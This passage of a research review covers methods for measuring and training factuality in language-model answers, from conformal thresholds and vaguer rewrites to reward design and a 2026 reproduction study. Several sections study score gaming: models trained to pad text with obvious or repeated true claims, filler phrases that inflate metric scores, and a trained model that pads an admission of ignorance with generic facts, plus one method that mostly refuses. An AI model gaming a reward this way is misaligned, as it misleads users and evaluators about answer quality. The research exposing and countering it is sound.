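As with conformal prediction in general, the probability is an average over prompts. If half the prompts are about famous people and half are about obscure ones, a system with an 80% guarantee could give fully correct answers for 95% of the famous people and 65% of the obscure ones. The guarantee also depends on new prompts resembling the calibration prompts, so it can fail if users start asking about something else.

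The share of fully correct answers also depends on which answers happen to be in the calibration set. Mohri and Hashimoto split their data in half at random 1,000 times, set the threshold on one half and tested it on the other. The share averaged very close to the target, but its standard deviation across splits was about nine percentage points. A developer who calibrates once on so few answers and aims for 80% could easily end up with 71% or 89%.

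Goren and colleagues, who set thresholds in a similar way, tested the effect of changing the prompts by calibrating on LongFact and then applying the thresholds to biographies. Error rates stayed broadly in line with the targets, though the results were worse than with matching prompts. This is mildly encouraging, but the test covered only one change of subject.

Later researchers have tried to make such guarantees more useful. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) describes one method from 2024 that adapts the promised level of correctness to keep answers more complete, and another whose guarantees depend on the context of the prompt. Both respond to weaknesses of a guarantee based on a single average.

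Deleting claims one by one can also break an argument, and Rubin-Toles and colleagues address this problem. In one of their examples, the original method deletes the second step of a mathematical solution but keeps the third, which depends on it. They therefore require every remaining claim to follow from the question, accepted knowledge and the claims before it. GPT-4o draws a graph of which claims depend on which, and the program chooses between groups of claims that each include everything they rely on. On mathematics problems, they reached 90% correctness by this stricter standard and kept at least 80% of the claims. The result is less informative about biographies, where most claims don't depend on one another.

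In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) offer a guarantee about the false discovery rate, the expected share of claims that are false (1 minus factuality). Such a guarantee is difficult because a stricter confidence threshold can increase this share. Suppose an answer has three true claims with confidences of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and a false one with 0.8. A threshold of 0.7 deletes two true claims and raises the false share from a quarter to a half.

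Prinster and colleagues' method starts with the strictest threshold and relaxes it only as long as the average error in the calibration set, with a safety margin, stays within the limit. The proof needs extra assumptions, including that replacing one calibration example doesn't change the outcome much. In a test on medical questions, they report that the method stayed closer to the target and kept more true claims than earlier ones. This kind of guarantee suits readers who can tolerate a few errors, because the program doesn't have to delete much of a text to remove the last error.

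### Making doubtful claims vaguer

Deleting a claim discards everything in it, including the parts that the model knows. A model that isn't sure of someone's exact birthday may still be sure of the year. Goren and colleagues' method, selective abstraction, tries to keep the part that is certain:

1. The model writes an answer, splits it into atomic propositions and states its confidence in each, from 0 to 100.
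2. For each proposition below the threshold, it writes an abstraction sequence, a list of versions that become less specific step by step. Each version must follow from the one before.
3. It states its confidence in every version, taking its confidence in the original as a starting point.
4. A program picks the most specific version whose confidence is above the threshold, or deletes the proposition if there is none.
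5. The model combines the chosen versions into a new text.

Suppose a model has a confidence of 60 that Alan Turing was born in London, 85 that he was born in England, and 97 that he was born in Europe. With a threshold of 80, the new text gives his birthplace as England. With a threshold of 90, it gives Europe, and with 98, it leaves out his birthplace.

The sequences averaged about four versions per proposition. Goren and colleagues read 150 of them and found that in 96% of the steps, the new version was less specific than the previous one and followed from it. Language models compared the chosen versions with the finished texts and judged that the final rewriting had fully preserved 96% of the versions.

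Goren and colleagues measure the lost detail with the information formula described earlier, which gives 0 to a claim that fits everyone and 1 to a claim that fits a single person. On this scale, "born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28.

### Vaguer claims compared with deleted ones

Goren and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.2, on the *FACTSCORE* biography prompts and on LongFact. They compared the methods by the area under the risk-coverage curve, where a smaller area means fewer errors for the same amount of retained information. The table shows how much smaller the area was with selective abstraction, averaged over the five models.

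| Compared with | Biographies | LongFact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deleting doubtful claims | 20.7% | 13.2% |
| Rewriting each doubtful claim freely | 7.1% | 8.3% |

Selective abstraction beat deletion for every model on both sets of prompts, with reductions between 9.9% and 35.6%. The second comparison, in which the model could make each doubtful claim vaguer or remove it but didn't write a sequence and choose from it, is closer. Most of the advantage over deletion therefore seems to come from allowing vaguer claims at all. Subtracting the percentages can't settle this, because the two comparisons cover different ranges of retention.

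Asking the model to revise the whole answer at once worked less well than selective abstraction. At the same level of retention, the share of false claims was 11 percentage points higher in revised biographies, and the gap grew to 20 points after two rounds. For LongFact, the gaps were 4 and 18 points. Together with the results for GPT-4V captions, this suggests that repeated self-revision is a poor way to correct long texts, at least with prompts this simple.

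The method depends on the model giving lower confidence to false claims than to true ones. With gpt-oss-120b, a randomly chosen true proposition had a 74% chance of getting a higher stated confidence than a false one. Goren and colleagues also tried asking the model whether a proposition was true and comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False", much as CapMAS does. This scored 35%, which is worse than guessing. It probably works better in CapMAS because the checker has the image, whereas gpt-oss-120b had only its memory.

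When the confidence is wrong, correction can leave many errors in the text or remove most of its detail. In a biography of the film director George Cukor by the smaller gpt-oss-20b, about 70% of the propositions in the draft were unsupported. With a threshold of 75, the text kept 68% of its information, but 38% of its propositions were unsupported. It still stated that Cukor died on 11 August 1993, although he died in January 1983. With a threshold of 98, the unsupported share fell to 17%, but the text kept only 18% of its information and contained sentences such as "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult."

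The extra steps also take time. In a test on ten biographies, gpt-oss-120b took 281 seconds per answer with selective abstraction and 109 without it. With a threshold of 80, selective abstraction reduced the unsupported share from 81% to 64% and kept 76% of the information.

### Objections to the information measure

The retention figures depend on the accuracy of counts from Wikidata, which records the birthplaces of only some of the people it lists. Goren and colleagues had an AI agent with web access independently estimate the counts for 500 claims. The information values from the two sets of counts were within 0.05 of each other for only half of the claims, and the average difference was 0.135. That is more than the difference between "born in London" and "born in England", so the measure is unreliable for a single claim. Totals for a whole set of answers are more trustworthy because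 errors in both directions largely cancel out, leaving an average bias of 0.027.

The measure also gives more weight to rare facts whether or not they are important, and better counts wouldn't fix this. Far more people are physicists than have a sister called Bronisława, so the measure assigns more information to the name of Marie Curie's sister than to Curie's own profession. An editing program could therefore keep most of the measured information in a biography and still lose what a reader most needs. The formula also assumes that everyone who fits a claim is equally likely to be its subject, which Goren and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification.

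People and language models also compared edited answers with unedited ones and generally judged the edited answers more useful, although the strength of this preference varied between models.

However, some edits can make a text more misleading. Qwen3-30B's answer about the Ice Bucket Challenge, a charity campaign, stated that it had raised $115 million in eight weeks and a further $2.8 million during the 2010s. Correction with a threshold of 90 reduced the unsupported share from 55% to 35% and kept 67% of the text's information. But it removed the $115 million and kept the $2.8 million, so a reader would conclude that the campaign had raised about a fortieth of the total originally stated.

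## Can the scores be raised without improving the text?

Adding enough supported claims to a text raises its factuality score, even if those claims tell the reader nothing new because they repeat a safe fact or state the obvious. Few people would add such claims on purpose, but a model trained on the score can learn to do it.

### Repeating safe facts and stating the obvious

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, point out that a biography of Joe Biden could get perfect factual precision by stating "Biden is a human" ten times. Padding also works in a text that contains errors. If S of a text's n claims are supported, adding r claims that are certain to pass gives:

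**factuality = (S + r) ÷ (n + r)**

The table pads the running example, the caption with 14 true claims and 6 false ones, with rewordings of "This is a photograph".

| Caption | Claims | Supported | Factuality | Coverage | F1 | F1@20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| With 10 rewordings | 30 | 24 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| With 40 rewordings | 60 | 54 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

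The padding leaves all six false claims in the text. A list of expected details limits how much padding can inflate the scores, because the padding matches nothing on the list and coverage stays the same. F1@20, however, counts every rewording towards its target of 20 supported claims, so padding raises both precision and recall.

To find out whether models could learn this, Jiang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, to write padded biographies. Some training examples stated the obvious, for instance that the actor Song Kang has a name and won't live forever. Others repeated one fact, such as that Adil Rami plays football, about twenty times.

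Their repair, Core, selects claims after the splitting and before the checking. It first gives each claim a weight for how informative it is. The user, or a language model, supplies a list H of statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "Adil Rami is a person" and "Adil Rami is famous". Another model estimates how probable the claim c is, given each statement h on the list:

**weight(c) = the lowest value of −log P(c given h) for any h in H**

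If the model gives the claim "Adil Rami has some abilities" a probability of 0.99, the claim's weight is 0.01. If it gives the claim that he joined AC Milan a probability of 0.01, that claim's weight is 4.6. Core then subtracts a small amount from every weight, which gives the least informative claims negative weights.

A program picks the set of claims with the largest total weight, under two conditions. No claim in the set may imply another, so twenty rewordings of one fact count once. A minimum share of the claims must also follow from the sentences they came from, which guards against claims the splitter invented. The usual checker then judges only the selected claims.

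| Biographies | *FACTSCORE* | *FACTSCORE* with Core |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trained to state the obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, trained to repeat itself | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained to state the obvious | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, trained to repeat itself | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without Core, GPT-2 scored far higher than the ordinary Mistral while conveying almost no information. Repetition raised GPT-2's score much less, probably because a model has to produce a true fact before it can repeat one.

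Jiang and colleagues also took ordinary biographies, made about half of the supported claims false, and added padding. Fewer than ten sentences of padding were enough for the altered biographies to outscore the originals on *FACTSCORE*. With Core, the altered biographies never outscored the originals.

Core can also lower the scores of texts that were not written to inflate them. On medical questions, with SAFE as the checker, adding Core lowered the score of ordinary answers from 83.4% to 71.3%. One possible reason is that Core sometimes keeps a long claim instead of its parts. If the splitter lists both "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969" and "Michael Collins was a pilot", Core keeps the long version, which fails if any detail is wrong. Scores with and without Core are therefore not comparable.

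Core measures how surprising a claim is, not how useful it is. A single unusual true fact would still score 100%. So would a paragraph of unusual facts about the wrong subject, unless the user adds Core's optional relevance check.

### Empty phrases

Some automatic metrics reward phrases that contain no claim. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested six metrics that score how consistent a summary is with its source. They found word pairs that were unusually common in the summaries each metric rated highest, and used them to build the phrase "the document discusses". They also tried a sentence asserting that the summary follows from the document.

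On a scale from 0 to 1, four of the metrics (SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck) scored these phrases alone more than 0.2 higher than the real summaries. Adding a phrase to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its factual errors. In an example the researchers chose for its large increase, MiniCheck's score for a claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49.

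The phrases hardly changed the scores from the sixth metric, a prompt to GPT-4o-mini, but this metric relied partly on the model's prior knowledge. When a source contradicted well-known facts, the metric scored a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the source was accurate.

Most of these metrics score the summary without first extracting its claims. A pipeline that does extract them, such as VeriScore, should find no claims in "the document discusses", so it is probably less vulnerable to this trick, although the researchers didn't test such a pipeline.

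### Training on factuality

Reinforcement learning makes a model's higher-scoring answers more likely, so it can train the model to exploit any weakness in the score. If the reward is factuality alone, short answers have an advantage, because stating one sure fact is much easier than stating fifty without a mistake. The advantage is larger if a single mistake removes the whole reward.

A score that also counts facts can still be raised without improving the text. In an early experiment for *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It said that he was an immigration attorney and that it had no details about him, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

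They therefore combine three rewards:

**reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W**

T is the number of claims that VeriScore extracts from the answer, and F is the number it counts as supported. W is 1 if a language model picks the answer over the untrained model's, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance matter. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The researchers made this practical during training by cutting VeriScore's checking time from about two minutes per answer to under five seconds.

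The 1 in T + 1 prevents division by zero, but it also favours longer answers. One true claim scores 0.50, nine score 0.90, and 49 score 0.98. The reward therefore gives some credit for detail even when λ is 0.

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different weights and tested it on six sets of prompts. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's.

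| Reward | Factuality | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Factuality | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Factuality and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Factuality and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

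The version trained on factuality and detail has the highest factuality of all and far more supported claims than the untrained model, yet GPT-4o judged its answers the worst. Chen and colleagues found that these answers contained more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. Answers can therefore have high factuality and many supported claims and still be worse.

Their main model uses factuality and relevance, with λ set to 0. Its published gains are 23.1 percentage points in factuality and 23% more supported claims, with no loss of overall quality as judged by GPT-4o.

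No human checked these results. The final test used VeriScore, the metric behind the reward, although different models extracted and checked the claims. The count of supported claims also includes repeated claims. In the paper's example, the untrained model lists the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine among the psychiatrists of Bellevue Hospital in New York. The trained model leaves him out, but it gives both the founding date and the street address twice.

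### Five training methods, tested again

In October 2026 Amatya and colleagues published an independent test of five methods for training models to be more factual:

- **FLAME** has a model write several answers, ranks them by factuality, and trains the model to prefer the better ones.
- **FactAlign** labels whole answers and single sentences as desirable or undesirable and trains on the labels.
- **KnowRL** rewards correct answers to short questions and gives partial credit for declining.
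- **FactGRPO** is their name for the method of Chen and colleagues.
- **FAITH** estimates whether the model knows the answer to a question, puts that estimate in the prompt, and rewards the model accordingly.

The researchers first tried to repeat each published result in its original setting, and none held up completely. FLAME's gain in factuality held up, but its answers won only 37.7% of comparisons with those of a conventionally trained model, against a published 51.2%. FactAlign's released model scored 2.7 points higher on F1@100 than the model it started from, while a version they trained themselves scored 2.6 points lower than its own starting model. KnowRL's released model improved mainly by refusing nearly every question. FAITH's last training stage added 0.3 points instead of the published 1.2.

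For FactGRPO, factuality rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general instructions, compared with published gains of about 20 on both. The number of supported claims fell slightly instead of rising.

They then applied all five methods to the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and scored the answers with VeriScore and web search. The filtered columns show factuality after a language model removed claims irrelevant to the prompt.

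| Model | Biographies: supported claims | Factuality | Filtered | Instructions: supported claims | Factuality | Filtered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 19.9 | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 18.2 | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 18.1 | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 20.8 | 58.2% | 47.1% |
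| FactGRPO | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 17.6 | 62.4% | 47.1% |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.1 | 10.1% | 9.7% |

No method gave a substantial gain over the untrained model. FAITH had the highest factuality for biographies, but its answers averaged 0.4 supported claims. It was trained on short questions with short answers, and its biographies then averaged three words. FactGRPO's one significant gain, on filtered F1@20 for biographies, was tiny and depended on the choice of K.

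Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of short questions about common misconceptions, fell from 41.6% to 23.1% with FactGRPO and to 17.0% with FAITH. With the other three methods, it stayed within two points of the untrained model's accuracy.

Amatya and colleagues also applied each method's reward to the other methods' answers. FLAME's reward ranked the untrained model's answers above FLAME's own. FactGRPO's reward scored FactGRPO's answers highest only because all the others failed its format check.

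### True claims that don't answer the question

About two fifths of the long answers contained irrelevant claims. Removing these claims lowered the factuality score by 4 to 7 points for biographies and 11 to 15 points for general instructions, because VeriScore counts any supported claim, even if it is irrelevant.

FactGRPO's reward has the same weakness. Asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model replied that it knew nothing about him and then explained what garden designers do. The answer earned 0.93 out of a possible 1 for factuality. A plain admission of ignorance contains no claims and would have earned 0. The relevance reward can't make up the difference, since it adds at most 0.1. (This answer came from an early run that left the relevance reward out altogether. A second run with the full reward behaved much the same.)

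The reward clearly allows padding, but the study gives little evidence that training increased it. Irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, the lowest rate among the methods that wrote long answers. The filter lowered FactGRPO's score on biographies by 4.1 points and the untrained model's by 6.8. FactGRPO lost more than the untrained model only on general instructions, where the drops were 15.3 and 12.7 points.

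The filter removes too many relevant claims. Two of the researchers checked a sample of its decisions, and where they agreed, 99% of the claims it kept were relevant but only 55% of those it removed were irrelevant. A more accurate filter might lower factuality by only about half as much. Song and colleagues had found a similar fault in SAFE's relevance filter.

### What the original researchers could reply

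Chen and colleagues have the strongest objection, which is that the reproduction trained for 400 steps instead of about 3,700 and adjusted a small set of added weights (an adapter) instead of the whole model. The average reward rose by only 0.014 during training, so the model had barely begun to learn from it. Amatya and colleagues acknowledge that the run covered a tenth of the training and so does not test the method.

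A central idea of FLAME is to train a model on its own answers, so that it doesn't learn to state things it doesn't know. Its developers could object that the first training stage in the common test used answers by people and by a different model, Llama-2-70B. FactAlign's developers could note that the failed retraining left out the general-purpose data they mix in. FactAlign reported a small loss without that data.

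KnowRL and FAITH are trained on short questions, which makes long biographies a hard test for them. This is a weaker defence for FAITH, because its paper presents it as a general method.

All five methods had smaller training budgets than in the original papers, and each was trained only once, so a second run might rank them differently. Most of the evaluation also relies on VeriScore, whose verdicts vary with the evidence and whose lists of claims vary between runs. The study is good evidence that the published gains are hard to obtain from the released materials, but much weaker evidence that the methods don't work at full scale.

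Only FAITH's developers had replied to questions when the study appeared. They supplied some missing data and confirmed that one configuration file was lost.

### Other results from 2026

*Only Say What You Know*, an earlier paper from May 2026, tried a VeriScore reward based on Chen and colleagues' work, and the results depended on the model. The table shows average F1@K over five sets of prompts.

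| Model | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 |

The gain for Llama supports the finding of Chen and colleagues, who used the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The gain is also fairly credible because it was reported by researchers who were proposing a rival method and had no reason to overstate this one's results. The near-zero results for the smaller Qwen models suggest that the gain doesn't occur in every model.

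In the rival method, a model labels each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and builds its answer mainly from the reliable ones. This raised Qwen3-8B's score to 70.6 and shortened its answers by 63%. F1@K may not reflect all the detail lost in the shorter answers, since it doesn't count supported claims beyond the target K.

*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the count of claims with a checklist of required and optional points for each question. Two language models each draft a checklist, and a third merges the drafts. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B with several rewards. One of these, "support", is 1 if an answer contains no unsupported sentence and 0 otherwise, which is much stricter than factuality.

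The averages below are calculated from the paper's results on three of its four test sets. They leave out the fourth, biographies written from memory, because the untrained model's coverage of 39% there looks like an error. Every trained version and a second untrained model scored about 4% or 5% on that set.

| Reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage | Claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 25.2% | 48.3% | 16.2 |
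| Support | 54.8% | 43.3% | 13.0 |
| Support, number of supported sentences, and preference | 40.9% | 54.5% | 21.3 |
| Support and checklist | 34.4% | 62.8% | 24.5 |
| Checklist | 12.9% | 71.2% | 38.2 |

Rewarding support alone made answers better supported but less detailed, while rewarding the checklist alone had the opposite effect. Combining the two rewards improved both measures. The reward that counts supported sentences, which resembles Chen and colleagues' formula, also improved both, although only one of the two judges found a clear rise in coverage.

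The case for the checklist is clearer with the second model, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Across the four test sets, rewarding both support and the checklist raised the share of fully supported answers from 21% to 50% and coverage from 36% to 46%. Rewarding support alone, or support and the number of sentences, also raised the share of fully supported answers to about 50%, but coverage fell to between 16% and 22%. In early runs with this model, answers became much shorter within a few training steps, so Wang and colleagues had to add a penalty for very short ones.

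These results are limited because the model was trained and tested with the same kind of checklist and the same instructions to the judge. It may have learned to get high scores from that judge.

Other researchers also reward answers for including what they should contain. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a list of facts prepared in advance and a penalty for length. *CCCaption* (2026) trains captioning models on both completeness and correctness. Padding with true sentences could still raise this kind of correctness score unless another part of the reward discourages it.

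To close this gap, *Eat Your Precision* (2026) counts a statement towards precision only if it is both correct and necessary. Its reward is a weighted harmonic mean of this precision and coverage. In the running example, ten rewordings of "This is a photograph" would lower precision from 0.70 to 0.47 (14 ÷ 30) instead of raising it to 0.80. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) removes sentences that are trivially true given the question, and treats copying from the sources as another way to exploit a faithfulness reward. Both fixes need a model to decide which statements are worth making, and nearly half of the claims that Amatya and colleagues' filter discarded as irrelevant were relevant.
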